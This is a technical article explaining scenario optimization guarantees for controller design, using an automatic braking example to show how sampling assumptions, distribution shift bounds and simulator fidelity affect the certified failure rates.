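# When Sampled Scenarios Represent Deployment: the Sampling Assumptions Behind Scenario Guarantees

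## What a scenario guarantee promises, and under which assumptions

Scenario optimization, or the scenario approach, is a method for choosing a design under uncertainty from a finite sample of situations. The designer collects N examples of what a system may face and picks the best design that works on all of them. A theorem then bounds how often this design will fail in unsampled situations. Control engineers use the method to tune controllers. For instance, *A Scenario-based Approach to Robust Control Design* (Crespo, Slagel and Kenny, 2024) proposes tuning strategies for an ensemble of scenarios, where each scenario may represent a different physical system or operating condition.

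Two approaches preceded scenario optimization. Robust optimization requires a design to work in every possible situation. Chance-constrained optimization, which goes back to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s, requires only that the design work with probability at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. Both usually lead to problems that computers cannot solve efficiently. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) replaced the infinite set of possible situations with N random draws from it. The result is an ordinary optimization problem with N constraints, but it leaves open how many draws are enough.

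### A braking controller as a scenario program

Take an automatic braking controller for a car. It has five tuned parameters, which form a vector θ. They are the weights that turn sensor readings about the vehicle ahead into a braking command. A scenario, written δ, is one sampled situation: an initial state (the gap between the two vehicles, their speeds, the grip of the road) together with a disturbance sequence (what the vehicle ahead does over the next few seconds). The safety requirement is that the gap never shrinks below a fixed margin. Let f(θ, δ) be this margin minus the smallest gap during the episode, so that f ≤ 0 means the car stayed safe, and let c(θ) measure how harshly the car brakes. The scenario program is then

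minimize c(θ) subject to f(θ, δ₁) ≤ 0, …, f(θ, δ_N) ≤ 0.

Its solution θ* is the decision, the gentlest controller that is safe in every sampled scenario. This setup is standard in control design. Campi and Garatti (2007) also treat the vector of controller parameters as the decision and impose one convex constraint for each possible version of the system.

The example assumes convexity, which means that if two parameter settings are both safe in a scenario, every setting on the straight line between them is also safe in that scenario, and that every local minimum of the cost is a global minimum. The braking program is convex if the command is a weighted sum of signals that the car's own braking does not influence, because the gap at each moment is then a linear function of θ. Feedback on the car's own speed or a neural network generally makes the program nonconvex. The more general theory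 comes further below.

Let P be the distribution from which the scenarios are sampled, and Q the distribution of situations the car will meet in deployment. The violation probability V(θ) of a fixed controller θ is the chance that it breaks the safety requirement on a new scenario drawn from P. The designer chooses a risk level ε, the largest violation probability that is tolerable, here 0.05. Since θ* depends on the sampled scenarios, V(θ*) is itself random. An unlucky sample may consist almost entirely of easy episodes, and the program will then return a controller that is too gentle. The confidence parameter β, here 10⁻⁶, caps the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that V(θ*) exceeds ε. The risk level therefore concerns a new scenario, while β concerns the batch of scenarios the engineers collected. A requirement of the form V(θ) ≤ ε is a chance constraint, so the scenario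 program gives, with confidence 1 − β, a solution to the chance-constrained problem that was too hard to solve directly.

One more notion carries most of the theory. A support constraint is a sampled scenario whose removal would change the solution. Calafiore and Campi proved that a convex program with d decision variables has at most d of them, however many scenarios it contains. With 753 scenarios and five parameters, then, at most five episodes shape the braking controller, and the engineers could delete any one of the others without altering θ* at all. This is why a design can generalize from the very data that produced it, with no separate test set: the sample has only a few handles on the result. (A convex cost such as c(θ) does not raise the count. One can rewrite it as a linear cost by adding a sixth variable, but Calafiore and Campi show that their argument works directly on the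 original five.)

### The theorem and the number of scenarios

In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved the central result. For a convex scenario program with d decision variables and N independent scenarios from P,

Pr{V(θ*) > ε} ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. The right-hand side is a binomial tail, the probability that a coin with chance ε of landing heads shows fewer than d heads in N tosses. The theorem assumes that the program has a unique solution, though a fixed tie-breaking rule can ensure uniqueness when several solutions exist. For fully supported programs, which have exactly d support constraints with probability one, the inequality becomes an equality, so improving the bound requires more information about the problem.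 With ten variables, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁵, the theorem requires 581 scenarios, compared with 1,344 under the earlier bound.

To find N one sets the sum equal to β and solves numerically. Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review of the field, also give a looser formula that needs only a pocket calculator, and credit it to Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*:

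N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/β) + d).

For the braking controller this is 40 × (13.82 + 5) = 752.6, so N = 753. The exact sum first drops below 10⁻⁶ at N = 459, so the simple formula requires almost 300 more scenarios than necessary. With 753 scenarios, the exact sum at ε = 0.05 is about 2 × 10⁻¹². Alternatively, the engineers could keep β at 10⁻⁶ and claim a risk level of about 0.031 instead of 0.05. All later calculations in this example still use N = 753 from the simple formula so that the results are comparable.

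β enters the formula through a logarithm, so lowering it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises N only from 753 to 1,306. With β at 10⁻⁶, cutting the risk level tenfold, to 0.005, raises N from 753 to 7,527. N does not depend on how many quantities describe a scenario, so it is the same whether an episode is a list of ten numbers or a long recording.

### Where the proofs use each assumption

Calafiore and Campi first proved a weaker statement, that the average of V(θ*) over all the samples the engineers might have drawn is at most d/(N + 1). In the proof, they draw N + 1 scenarios, set one aside, solve the program on the rest, and check whether the solution is safe in the one set aside. They repeat this for every scenario. The check can fail only if the missing scenario is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1 scenarios, and there are at most d of those. So at most d of the N + 1 checks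 fail, whatever the sample. If the order of the scenarios carries no information, a new scenario is in the same position as any of those set aside, and the chance that θ* fails on it is at most d/(N + 1). For the braking controller, that is 5/754, or about 0.66%.

The last step needs only exchangeability, which means that the scenarios' joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but so are many dependent samples, such as cards dealt from a shuffled deck. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, states this step as a lemma for exchangeable data. A new scenario can break the requirement only if, in the pooled sample of N + 1, it would be one of the scenarios that determine the decision or one that the designer has discarded. With r discarded scenarios, the average bound becomes (r + d)/(N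 + 1), provided that the discarding rule does not depend on the scenarios' order. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that builds a set around a forecast so that the set contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, had already derived the average bound from conformal arguments, and remark that exchangeability could replace independence in some of their results.

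The 0.66% average is taken over samples as well as over situations on the road, but the engineers will draw only one sample. The average would be the same if every sample yielded a controller that fails 0.66% of the time, or if about one sample in 150 yielded a controller that always fails and the rest yielded controllers that never fail. Markov's inequality is the only general way to turn the average into a confidence statement. By this inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. Calafiore and Campi used it to obtain N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1. For the braking controller, this bound requires 99,999,999 scenarios, whereas the binomial sum requires 459.

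The high-confidence bound depends on independence and cannot be proved from exchangeability alone. Suppose a simpler controller has a single parameter, a braking margin set just large enough for the hardest sampled scenario. Engineers draw 753 situations without replacement from a list of 754, no two equally hard, and the car then meets the one that remains. The 754 situations are exchangeable but not independent. If the remaining one is the hardest on the list, the car is certain to fail; otherwise it is certain to be safe. The average failure rate is exactly 1/754, as the average bound allows. But the chance of getting a controller that fails more than 5% of the time is also 1/754, about 0.13%. With independent draws, the theorem puts that chance at 0.95⁷⁵³, which is below 10⁻¹⁶. Calafiore does not claim the high-confidence bound under exchangeability alone, and he leaves dependent time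 series out of his scope.

The proof by Campi and Garatti shows where independence enters. They start with fully supported programs and sort all possible samples into C(N, d) groups according to which d scenarios are the support constraints. For the group in which these are the first d scenarios, let α be the violation probability of the solution computed from those d alone. The full sample belongs to this group exactly when that solution is also safe in the other N − d scenarios. Because these are independent of the first d and of one another, and come from the same P, the probability of that is (1 − α)^(N−d). With α = 0.05 and N = 753 it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. A bad controller is very unlikely to pass so many independent trials, and this exponential factor is why β is so small. The exponent N − d would not be justified if the trials were not independent.

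Symmetry does the rest. All C(N, d) groups are equally probable and together they exhaust the possibilities, so their probabilities add up to one. The same holds for any sample size m ≥ d, which gives a whole family of equations:

C(m, d) ∫ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d,

where F is the distribution of the violation probability after only d scenarios. A single distribution satisfies them all, F(α) = α^d. (After five scenarios, then, the braking controller would have a violation probability below 0.05 with a chance of about 3 in 10 million, which is a useful reminder of how little five scenarios prove.) With F known, integrating the same expression from ε to 1 produces the binomial sum. For convex programs that are not fully supported, the authors generalize the notion of a solution, shift the constraints by small random amounts where necessary, and let the shifts shrink to zero.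 What comes out is the inequality, so a lack of support constraints can only help.

Convexity is needed only to cap the number of support constraints at d before anyone has seen the data. Garatti and Campi (2021), in *The risk of making decisions from data*, extend the theory to non-convex optimization and to decision rules that are not optimizations at all. The guarantee then depends on the "complexity" of the decision, roughly the number of scenarios that suffice to reproduce it, which the designer learns only after solving the problem. The rule must also meet three conditions, which Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026) list in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*. The order of the scenarios must not matter, the decision must stay the same when the designer adds scenarios it already handles, and it must change when an added scenario contradicts it. Choosing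 the controller that minimizes the objective among those safe in every scenario meets all three, given a fixed rule for ties. Ordinary neural network training usually fails the second, because each extra example slightly changes the weights even when the network already handles it. For learned controllers, therefore, convexity is easier to give up than these conditions, and the training procedure needs to be checked against them. Both papers still assume independent draws from one distribution and a design rule fixed before the scenarios arrive.

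### Any distribution, as long as it is the same one

Statisticians call such guarantees distribution-free because the binomial sum depends on N, d and ε but not on P. The bound therefore holds whether the scenarios cluster, have long tails or follow no known formula, and the engineers need not know or estimate P. Campi and Garatti illustrate this by drawing 1,650 points in the plane from an unknown density and constructing the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. With confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip contains at least 99% of the probability, whatever the density.

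The theorem bounds the violation probability only under P, the distribution that the scenarios were drawn from. Calafiore and Campi point out that P plays a "double role" because the scenarios come from it and the violation probability is a probability under it. Neither proof mentions Q. To read V(θ*) ≤ 0.05 as a statement about the car on the road, one must also assume that Q equals P, which no number of samples from P can establish. The average bound needs the same assumption, since the new situation must be exchangeable with the sampled ones and hence have the same distribution.

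Suppose that icy roads make up 0.2% of P. A sample of 753 scenarios then has about a 22% chance of containing no ice at all, and θ* may well be a controller that fails on every icy road. Under P this hardly matters, because it adds only 0.2 percentage points to a violation probability that may go up to 5%. In a northern winter, where ice might make up 20% of the situations, the same controller fails at least 20% of the time. The guarantee is still correct, because it only bounds the violation probability under P.

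P is sometimes not a frequency. Calafiore and Campi allow it to express only how much importance the designer attaches to different situations. The mathematics is unchanged, but 0.05 is then a share of the designer's weights and does not measure how many braking episodes in a hundred will end badly. Geng and Xie put a fixed underlying distribution first among the field's assumptions. Without it, the chance constraint must hold for every distribution in a set, which is a harder problem.

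In practice, the assumptions fail in six main ways. Scenarios may come from the wrong source, as when a simulator produces braking episodes that differ from those on real roads. The engineers may not know how often conditions such as ice, fog or worn tyres occur, so any P over those conditions is partly a guess. The controller may change its surroundings, as when a car that brakes early affects how nearby drivers behave, and Q then depends on θ*. Scenarios cut from the same drive share weather, road and driver, so 753 of them can carry far less information than 753 independent ones. Traffic, vehicles and sensors drift after sampling ends, so a Q that matched P in the first month may not match it in the second year. Finally, an engineer may study where the current design fails and then add scenarios of that kind or rewrite the program, which makes the sample or the rule depend on the design.

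## Carrying a guarantee over to a different distribution

In most of the failures just listed, the engineers have scenarios from P, but the car meets situations from a different distribution Q. V_P(θ) is the violation probability of controller θ under P, and V_Q(θ) is its violation probability on the road, under Q.

Without an assumption that links Q to P, a bound on V_P implies nothing about V_Q. Let F be the set of situations in which the finished controller θ* breaks the safety requirement, and suppose that P gives F a probability of 0.03, below the tolerated 0.05. Let Q be the distribution we get by drawing situations from P and keeping only those in F. The car fails in every situation drawn from Q. P could have produced all of these situations, so requiring that deployment contain nothing new would not rule out this Q. Mixtures of P and Q produce every failure rate between 3% and 100%.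 Using more scenarios tends to shrink F, but the construction works whenever P(F) is above zero.

### Two transfer bounds

The total variation distance between P and Q, written τ here, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. A failure of the controller is such an event, so

V_Q(θ) = Q(F) ≤ P(F) + τ = V_P(θ) + τ.

The density ratio is the number of times likelier a situation is under Q than under P. Let p and q be the two densities, and suppose that q(δ) ≤ M p(δ) for every situation δ. Integrating both sides over F gives

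V_Q(θ) ≤ M V_P(θ).

M is at least 1 because both densities integrate to 1, and it is finite only if P covers every situation that Q can produce.

In the earlier example, ice makes up 0.2% of P and 20% of Q. If P and Q agree in all other respects, the total variation distance τ is 0.198 and the largest density ratio is 100. For a controller that fails on ice and nowhere else, V_P is 0.002. The total variation bound is then 0.002 + 0.198 = 0.2, and the density-ratio bound is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2. Both equal the controller's failure rate on the winter roads. If the controller also fails on some dry roads, so that V_P is 0.02, the total variation bound rises to 0.218. The density-ratio bound rises to 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The density-ratio bound is better for very safe controllers because it shrinks in proportion to V_P, while the total variation bound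 never falls below τ.

Tightening either bound requires more information about Q. Moving probability τ from safe situations into F gives a Q that meets the total variation bound exactly. If M V_P is at most 1, multiplying the density on F by M and lowering it elsewhere gives a Q that meets the density-ratio bound exactly.

### Ambiguity sets and stricter risk levels

Engineers seldom know Q, but they may be willing to assume that it lies near P. They can then ask for a controller that is safe under every distribution near P. An ambiguity set 𝒜 is the set of distributions that the guarantee must cover, and the ambiguous chance constraint is

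V_Q(θ) ≤ ε for every Q in 𝒜.

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets followed his model and contained all distributions with given moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so these sets include many implausible ones. Later work turned to sets of the form {Q : D(Q, P) ≤ ρ}, where D measures how far Q is from the reference distribution P and the ambiguity radius ρ determines the set's size. When ρ = 0, the set contains only P, and the robust constraint reduces to the ordinary chance constraint.

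For many choices of D, the ambiguous constraint is no harder to handle than the ordinary one. Jiang and Guan (2013) proved this for the φ-divergences in *Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program*. A φ-divergence averages a convex function φ of the density ratio over P, with φ(1) = 0. Examples include total variation and the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For these divergences, the ambiguous constraint at level ε is equivalent to the ordinary constraint V_P(θ) ≤ ε′, where ε′ is at most ε and depends only on φ, ρ and ε. The result requires either that φ(x)/x grow without limit, as it does for Kullback-Leibler, or that the reference density be positive everywhere.

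Jiang and Guan's proof uses duality, but a shorter argument shows why a single number is enough. Suppose that P gives the failure set F probability v and that Q gives it a larger probability w. Since φ is convex, the Q closest to P with this property is the one that multiplies the density by w/v throughout F and by (1 − w)/(1 − v) everywhere else. Its divergence from P is

v φ(w/v) + (1 − v) φ((1 − w)/(1 − v)).

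This expression contains no trace of where F lies or what kind of failures it contains. The worst w that a radius ρ permits therefore depends on the controller only through v, and the engineers need only keep v low enough. For total variation the rule is ε′ = ε − τ. (Jiang and Guan subtract half of their variation distance, which is twice the total variation distance.) For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, ε′ is the solution of

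ρ = ε ln(ε/ε′) + (1 − ε) ln((1 − ε)/(1 − ε′)).

With ε = 0.05, ε′ is about 0.02 for a radius of 0.016 and about 0.0027 for a radius of 0.1. Moment sets do not allow this shortcut, because their worst case depends on how far the failures lie from the mean.

*On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) extends a 2016 result by Tseng, Bitar and Tang to any design method that comes with a confidence bound under P, including scenario programs. The engineers draw their scenarios from P and solve the same scenario program as before, but choose N for the level ε′. With confidence 1 − β, V_P(θ*) is then at most ε′, and whenever this holds, V_Q(θ*) is at most ε for every Q in the ambiguity set. β therefore only has to cover the event that V_P(θ*) exceeds ε′, however many distributions the set contains. Q may depend on the finished controller,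 as long as Q stays inside the set. The argument does not use convexity, so it also applies to the non-convex guarantees of Garatti and Campi.

### The braking controller under both bounds

If the engineers assume that Q lies within a total variation distance of 0.03 from P, they must certify the controller at 0.02 to keep the failure rate on the road to at most 0.05. The simple formula then gives N = (2/0.02)(13.82 + 5), or 1,882 scenarios. If they assume instead that no situation is more than twice as likely on the road as in the sample, they must certify at 0.025, which takes 1,506 scenarios. The exact binomial sum would require 1,162 and 928 scenarios, respectively. For each risk level under P, the following table gives the number of scenarios needed and the largest shift under which the 5% target still holds on the road.

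| Risk level certified under P | Scenarios N | Total variation distance covered | Density ratio covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 753 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 941 | 0.01 | 1.25 |
| 0.025 | 1,506 | 0.025 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 1,882 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 3,764 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 37,632 | 0.049 | 50 |

At a total variation distance of 0.05 or more, no sample size suffices, because ε − τ leaves no positive level to certify. At a distance of 0.05, even a controller with V_P = 0.01 could fail 6% of the time. A density ratio M, however large, always leaves a positive level ε/M, which the engineers can in principle certify by drawing enough scenarios. The ratio of 100 between winter and summer ice calls for 75,263 scenarios. Adding scenarios to a program can also make its optimal controller more aggressive, and never makes it gentler.

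For engineers who already have 753 scenarios, the exact sum certifies that their controller's violation probability is at most about 0.031. The controller therefore meets the 5% target under any Q within a total variation distance of about 0.019 of the sampling distribution, or with a density ratio of up to about 1.6 relative to it.

Heinlein and colleagues compared the measures at a stricter target of ε = 0.01. They took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2, and for each measure found the reference distribution whose ambiguity set covered all 25 with the smallest radius. The density-ratio set needed M = 2.05, which reduced the level from 0.01 to 0.0049. A set based on the χ² distance reduced it to 0.0003, and sets based on total variation, Kullback-Leibler and the Hellinger distance reduced it to zero at the precision reported. In this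 example the density ratio gave the highest level for every target below 0.4, and the other measures did better only for looser targets.

Another test of the density-ratio bound used a controller that plans two steps ahead for a simple moving system subject to a constant random push. The 1,000 scenarios came from a uniform distribution over a square of possible pushes, but the real pushes came only from the square's four corners, where their density was four times that of the scenarios. The design was repeated 800 times, and each controller's failure rate was measured on 40,000 trajectories. The bounds lay slightly above the measured failure rates and followed the shape of their distribution. The corners were chosen as an estimated worst case, so a worst-case bound should be close to the true failure rate here. A milder shift with the same maximum ratio would leave a larger gap.

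A constant push is also a favourable case, because each trajectory contains only one random draw. A braking scenario includes a whole sequence of disturbances, and if these are independent, the density ratio of the sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. A ratio of only 1.1 at each of thirty steps gives a ratio of about 17 for the episode, which requires about 13,000 scenarios. Total variation distances at most add up over the steps, so a distance of 0.001 at each of thirty steps gives at most 0.03 for the episode.

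### When a fixed share of situations is arbitrary

Engineers may trust their scenarios for most of what the car will meet and have no idea about the rest. The statistician Peter Huber proposed a model for this in 1964. In Huber contamination, a share η of situations comes from an arbitrary distribution R:

Q = (1 − η)P + ηR.

In the worst case every situation from R is a failure, so V_Q(θ) ≤ (1 − η)V_P(θ) + η. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) derives this worst case for general losses, as (1 − η) times the average loss under the reference distribution plus η times the largest possible loss, and notes that the result can be infinite when losses have no upper limit. A violation probability avoids that problem because every failure counts as 1, but for the same reason it treats a slight breach of the safety margin the same as a crash at full speed.

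The stricter level is now (ε − η)/(1 − η). With η = 0.03 the engineers certify at about 0.0206, using 1,826 scenarios. This is slightly fewer than the 1,882 needed for a total variation distance of 0.03, because every contaminated distribution lies inside the total variation set of the same radius, as Chen and colleagues note. If the arbitrary share reaches 5%, it equals the whole tolerance, and no controller can be certified, however well it performs on P.

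The reverse case needs far fewer extra scenarios. Suppose that 3% of what P produces never occurs on the road, perhaps because the simulator generates some impossible manoeuvres, and that Q is what remains of P without them. The density ratio is then at most 1/0.97, so the engineers certify at 0.0485 and need 776 scenarios. Covering 3% of unknown situations adds 1,073 scenarios to the original 753, while 3% of superfluous ones adds only 23. A total variation set allows both changes at once. An engineer who is unsure how broadly to sample should therefore include doubtful situations, although each one may make the controller brake more harshly.

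### Where both distances break down

Neither distance depends on how similar two situations are. Suppose that a simulator rounds the initial gap between the vehicles to the nearest 10 centimetres, while real gaps take any value. The gap is then an exact multiple of 10 centimetres with probability 1 under P and 0 under Q, so the total variation distance is 1 and the density ratio is infinite. Yet every real episode may have a simulated counterpart whose gap differs by at most 5 centimetres. The controller would probably behave almost identically in both, but neither bound guarantees anything. The same thing happens when the reference distribution is the recorded sample itself, which consists of 753 isolated points. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, note that Jiang and Guan avoid this by smoothing the sample into a continuous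 density. Sets of distributions based on transport distance, which measures how far probability must move, account for similarity directly, but a stricter risk level is no longer enough to handle them.

Even two smooth distributions that are close together can have a density ratio that grows without limit in the tails. For example, two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, whose means differ by a tenth of that standard deviation, have a total variation distance of only about 0.04, but their density ratio is unbounded. Heinlein and colleagues treat the reference distribution as something the designer may choose, and choosing a wider one bounds the ratio. If the engineers sample from a normal distribution with a 20% larger standard deviation, the ratio is at most about 1.21 and 914 scenarios suffice. Deliberately sampling from a different distribution is also useful for other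 purposes, especially for rare failures.

τ and M are harder to justify, because they are assumptions about the road that data can rarely confirm. Jiang and Guan show how to set the Kullback-Leibler radius when each situation falls into one of B categories and the reference distribution is estimated from n records of the real process. The radius is then approximately a χ² quantile with B − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. For 30 categories, 2,000 records and 95% confidence, it is about 0.011, and the braking controller would need to be certified at about 0.024. But the radius has a 5% chance of being too small, so a β of 10⁻⁶ adds almost nothing to the overall confidence. Jiang and Guan add that there is little guidance in the literature for continuous distributions, and that the required sample becomes large when a situation has many dimensions.

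The number of episodes needed to tell two distributions apart is easy to underestimate. Suppose engineers describe each episode by ten quantities and divide each quantity into six ranges, which gives about 60 million cells. Let P be uniform over all the cells and Q be uniform over a random half of them, without the engineers knowing which half. The total variation distance is then 0.5 and the density ratio is 2. If the engineers collect 753 episodes from each distribution, there is about a 98% chance that no cell occurs twice in the combined data. In that case the two samples look exactly as they would if Q equalled P, and no statistical test can distinguish a distance of 0.5 from zero.

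The engineers can estimate M once they assume something about how P and Q differ. If P and Q differ only in their shares of dry, wet and icy roads, M is the largest ratio between the corresponding shares, and the engineers can estimate it by counting road records. They cannot confirm from these counts that the icy episodes in the sample resemble those on the road.

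## Scenarios produced by a simulator

Engineers may record only a few hundred braking episodes on real roads, while a simulator can generate a million overnight. For simulated scenarios, P is the distribution built into the program. A random number generator picks the situation, and the program's equations determine what happens next. Simulated scenarios satisfy the theorem's assumptions better than most recorded ones because the draws are independent and share one distribution. The resulting certificate bounds how often θ* fails in new episodes from the same program.

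The failure rate on the road is V_Q(θ*) = V_P(θ*) + (V_Q(θ*) − V_P(θ*)). Extra scenarios reduce the bound on V_P(θ*), the failure rate in the simulator. At β = 10⁻⁶, that bound falls from 3.1% with 753 scenarios to 0.31% with 7,530 and 0.002% with a million. The difference in brackets is the fidelity error, which doesn't depend directly on the number of scenarios, N. If the simulator misses failures that occur in 4% of road episodes, the bound for the road is 7.1% with 753 scenarios, 4.3% with 7,530 and 4.0% with a million.

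Optimization makes the fidelity error more dangerous. θ* brakes as gently as the sample allows, so the car keeps exactly the required margin in the episodes that are support constraints. If the simulator is even slightly too optimistic about those episodes, the real car violates the requirement in them.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) give a recent example of such a certificate in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They trained neural network controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a four-rotor drone, drawing the starting states uniformly from an ellipsoid. After training a controller on a set of scenarios, they tested it on fresh ones. They added any failure to the training set, retrained the controller, and restarted the test from zero. A controller that passes has, with 99% confidence, at most a 1% chance of breaking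 a constraint or missing a stated performance level. An unbroken run of 459 fresh successes is enough for that claim. Whenever a controller passed, they enlarged the ellipsoid and repeated the process. Controllers from standard reinforcement learning failed the test, with violation rates between 2.6% and 54%.

Curcio and colleagues then flew the drone controllers in a second, more detailed simulator supplied by the drone's manufacturer. The first-stage controllers had a valid 1% certificate on the smallest ellipsoid, but they did not complete the course, and one crashed. The final-stage controllers completed it and later flew the real drone. The paper concludes that a large verified region is essential for transfer. That may be right, but the final-stage controllers had also trained longer and on harder scenarios, and the course differed from the verified task in its starting states as well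 as its physics.

The comparison controller in the same experiments had no sampling error. It was computed from a linear model and proven stable under that model's assumptions. It still failed on the real drone when a large fan disturbed the flight, and the paper attributes this mainly to the mismatch between model and drone.

### Where a simulator and the road differ

Let F_sim be the set of situations in which the controller fails according to the simulator, and F_real the set in which it would fail in reality. The fidelity error then splits into two parts:

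V_Q − V_P = [Q(F_real) − Q(F_sim)] + [Q(F_sim) − P(F_sim)].

The left bracket is the outcome error, which arises when the same situation ends differently in the simulator and on the road. The right bracket is the frequency error, which arises when situations occur in different proportions between the two.

Wrong dynamics and wrong sensor models both cause outcome error. Suppose the simulator omits a delay of 0.1 seconds between the braking command and the brakes' response. At 20 metres per second, the real car travels two metres further than the simulated one. The delay reduces the margin in every fast episode, so the car fails in each one where the simulated margin was under two metres. If the simulated radar is free of noise, the real controller receives readings unlike any it had in the simulator, and a neural network may respond to them erratically. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer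 via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lists sensor noise, actuator delays, ranges of commands that have no effect, and uncertain physical parameters as reasons why real systems vary where simple models do not.

When a simulator gets other road users' behaviour wrong, the result is usually frequency error, because the disturbance sequence is part of the scenario. For example, simulated drivers may brake smoothly where real ones brake hard, release and brake again. The other source of frequency error is an unrealistic mix of situations, such as the wrong share of icy roads. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, list both the collective behaviour of interacting agents and a new region or season among the common reasons why the deployment distribution differs from the one behind the data. Robot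 engineers often randomize the simulator's parameters during training (domain randomization), but they still have to choose a distribution for the parameters.

The total variation bound from the previous section covers frequency error but not outcome error, which would remain even if the simulator drew situations in exactly the right proportions.

### Paired runs and a tighter margin

Engineers can measure outcome error by running the same controller in the same situation on a test track and in the simulator. Let D = f_real − f_sim. Since f is the required margin minus the smallest gap, a positive D means the real car came closer to the vehicle ahead than the simulator predicted. Suppose D exceeds some number g with probability at most ε₂. The engineers replace the constraint f_sim ≤ 0 with f_sim ≤ −g and certify the new constraint at level ε₁. The real car can fail only if f_sim > −g or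 D > g, so its failure rate is at most ε₁ + ε₂.

For the braking controller, the engineers might split the 5% into ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.02. The simple formula then requires 1,255 simulated scenarios, which take almost no effort to generate. For g, they can use the largest D in n paired runs. This is a scenario program with one decision variable, so the chance that D exceeds g with probability greater than ε₂ is at most (1 − ε₂)ⁿ. The engineers therefore need 149 paired runs for 95% confidence and 684 for a confidence parameter of 10⁻⁶. Both the simulated and the paired runs must draw their situations from the road distribution, since pairing does not correct frequency error. The new constraint also produces a new controller, but the paired runs measured the gap for the old one. The engineers must therefore run new pairs or measure a gap that does not depend on the controller.

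Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) developed an early form of this repair in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. They tested whether a four-legged robot reaches a commanded speed without overshooting and then holds it, using a margin that is positive when the robot succeeds. They proved that the worst expected margin on hardware is at least the worst expected margin in simulation minus the largest expected gap between the two. To find the worst simulated margin and the largest gap, they used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next test.

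The worst simulated margin was 0.014, so the robot passed in simulation. The largest gap between simulation and the laboratory was 0.105, which lowers the guaranteed margin to 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091. The worst laboratory run had a margin of −0.0454, a failure that did not occur in simulation but was within the corrected bound. On a stone ramp outdoors, the gap rose to 0.127, so a gap measured in one place may not hold in another. The method bounds average margins and does not directly bound how often the robot fails. It also assumes that the margin varies smoothly with the commanded speed, and the user must supply the smoothness constant.

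Later the same year, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, removed the dependence on the controller by measuring the gap over a single time step. They drove small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech's Robotarium test bed to random positions, gave them random commands, and compared each movement with the prediction of a simple model. The largest discrepancy in 600 samples was 0.198. By the formula above, a new discrepancy exceeds this value at most 0.5% of the time, with 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot they used 100 samples, which raised this limit to 3%.

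They then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the model. They tried at least ten controllers, until one had at least a 99% chance of success in the disturbed model, again with 95% confidence. The chosen controllers passed all 40 later tests on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one. From these tests alone, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one.

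The weak point is going from one step to a whole episode. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the measured gap, 63% of 200-step episodes contain at least one such step. The model's disturbances are also random in direction, so they largely cancel over many steps, whereas weak brakes cause an error in the same direction at every step. A controller can therefore pass tests with random disturbances and still fail when the brakes are weak.

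More recent work lets the gap vary with the robot's state and command. Sangeerth and colleagues first proposed such a gap function for simulators without randomness. They tested the resulting controller on a small wheeled robot in Gazebo, a simulator with random effects, and the robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from a single starting point. Their 2026 method repeats every simulated step 1,000 times, compares the average with the simple model, and adds an allowance for the remaining statistical error. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which bounds its failure rate from that starting point at 0.3% with 95% confidence.

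The theorem guarantees less than this result suggests. It covers only the robot's average movement, and the proof behind the stated 95.95% guarantee treats one state and command at a time, although the controller needs the bound to hold for all of them at once. The fitted gap is also very wide, at about 0.112 per step for each position coordinate, while the robot at top speed moves 0.01 per step in the simple model. Both sides of the comparison are computer models, so the guarantee holds in the real world only if Gazebo matches it. The paper leaves comparison with real data to future work.

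### Correcting a simulated failure rate

Paired runs can also correct the simulator's estimate of how often a controller fails. Let Y be 1 if the controller fails in a real situation and 0 otherwise, and let Ŷ be the simulated outcome for the same situation. The real failure rate is the average of Ŷ plus the average of Y − Ŷ. Engineers can estimate the average of Ŷ precisely from a large number M of simulated runs, and the average of Y − Ŷ from a small number n of pairs. The sum is correct on average however inaccurate the simulator is. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, where the predictions usually come from a machine learning model.

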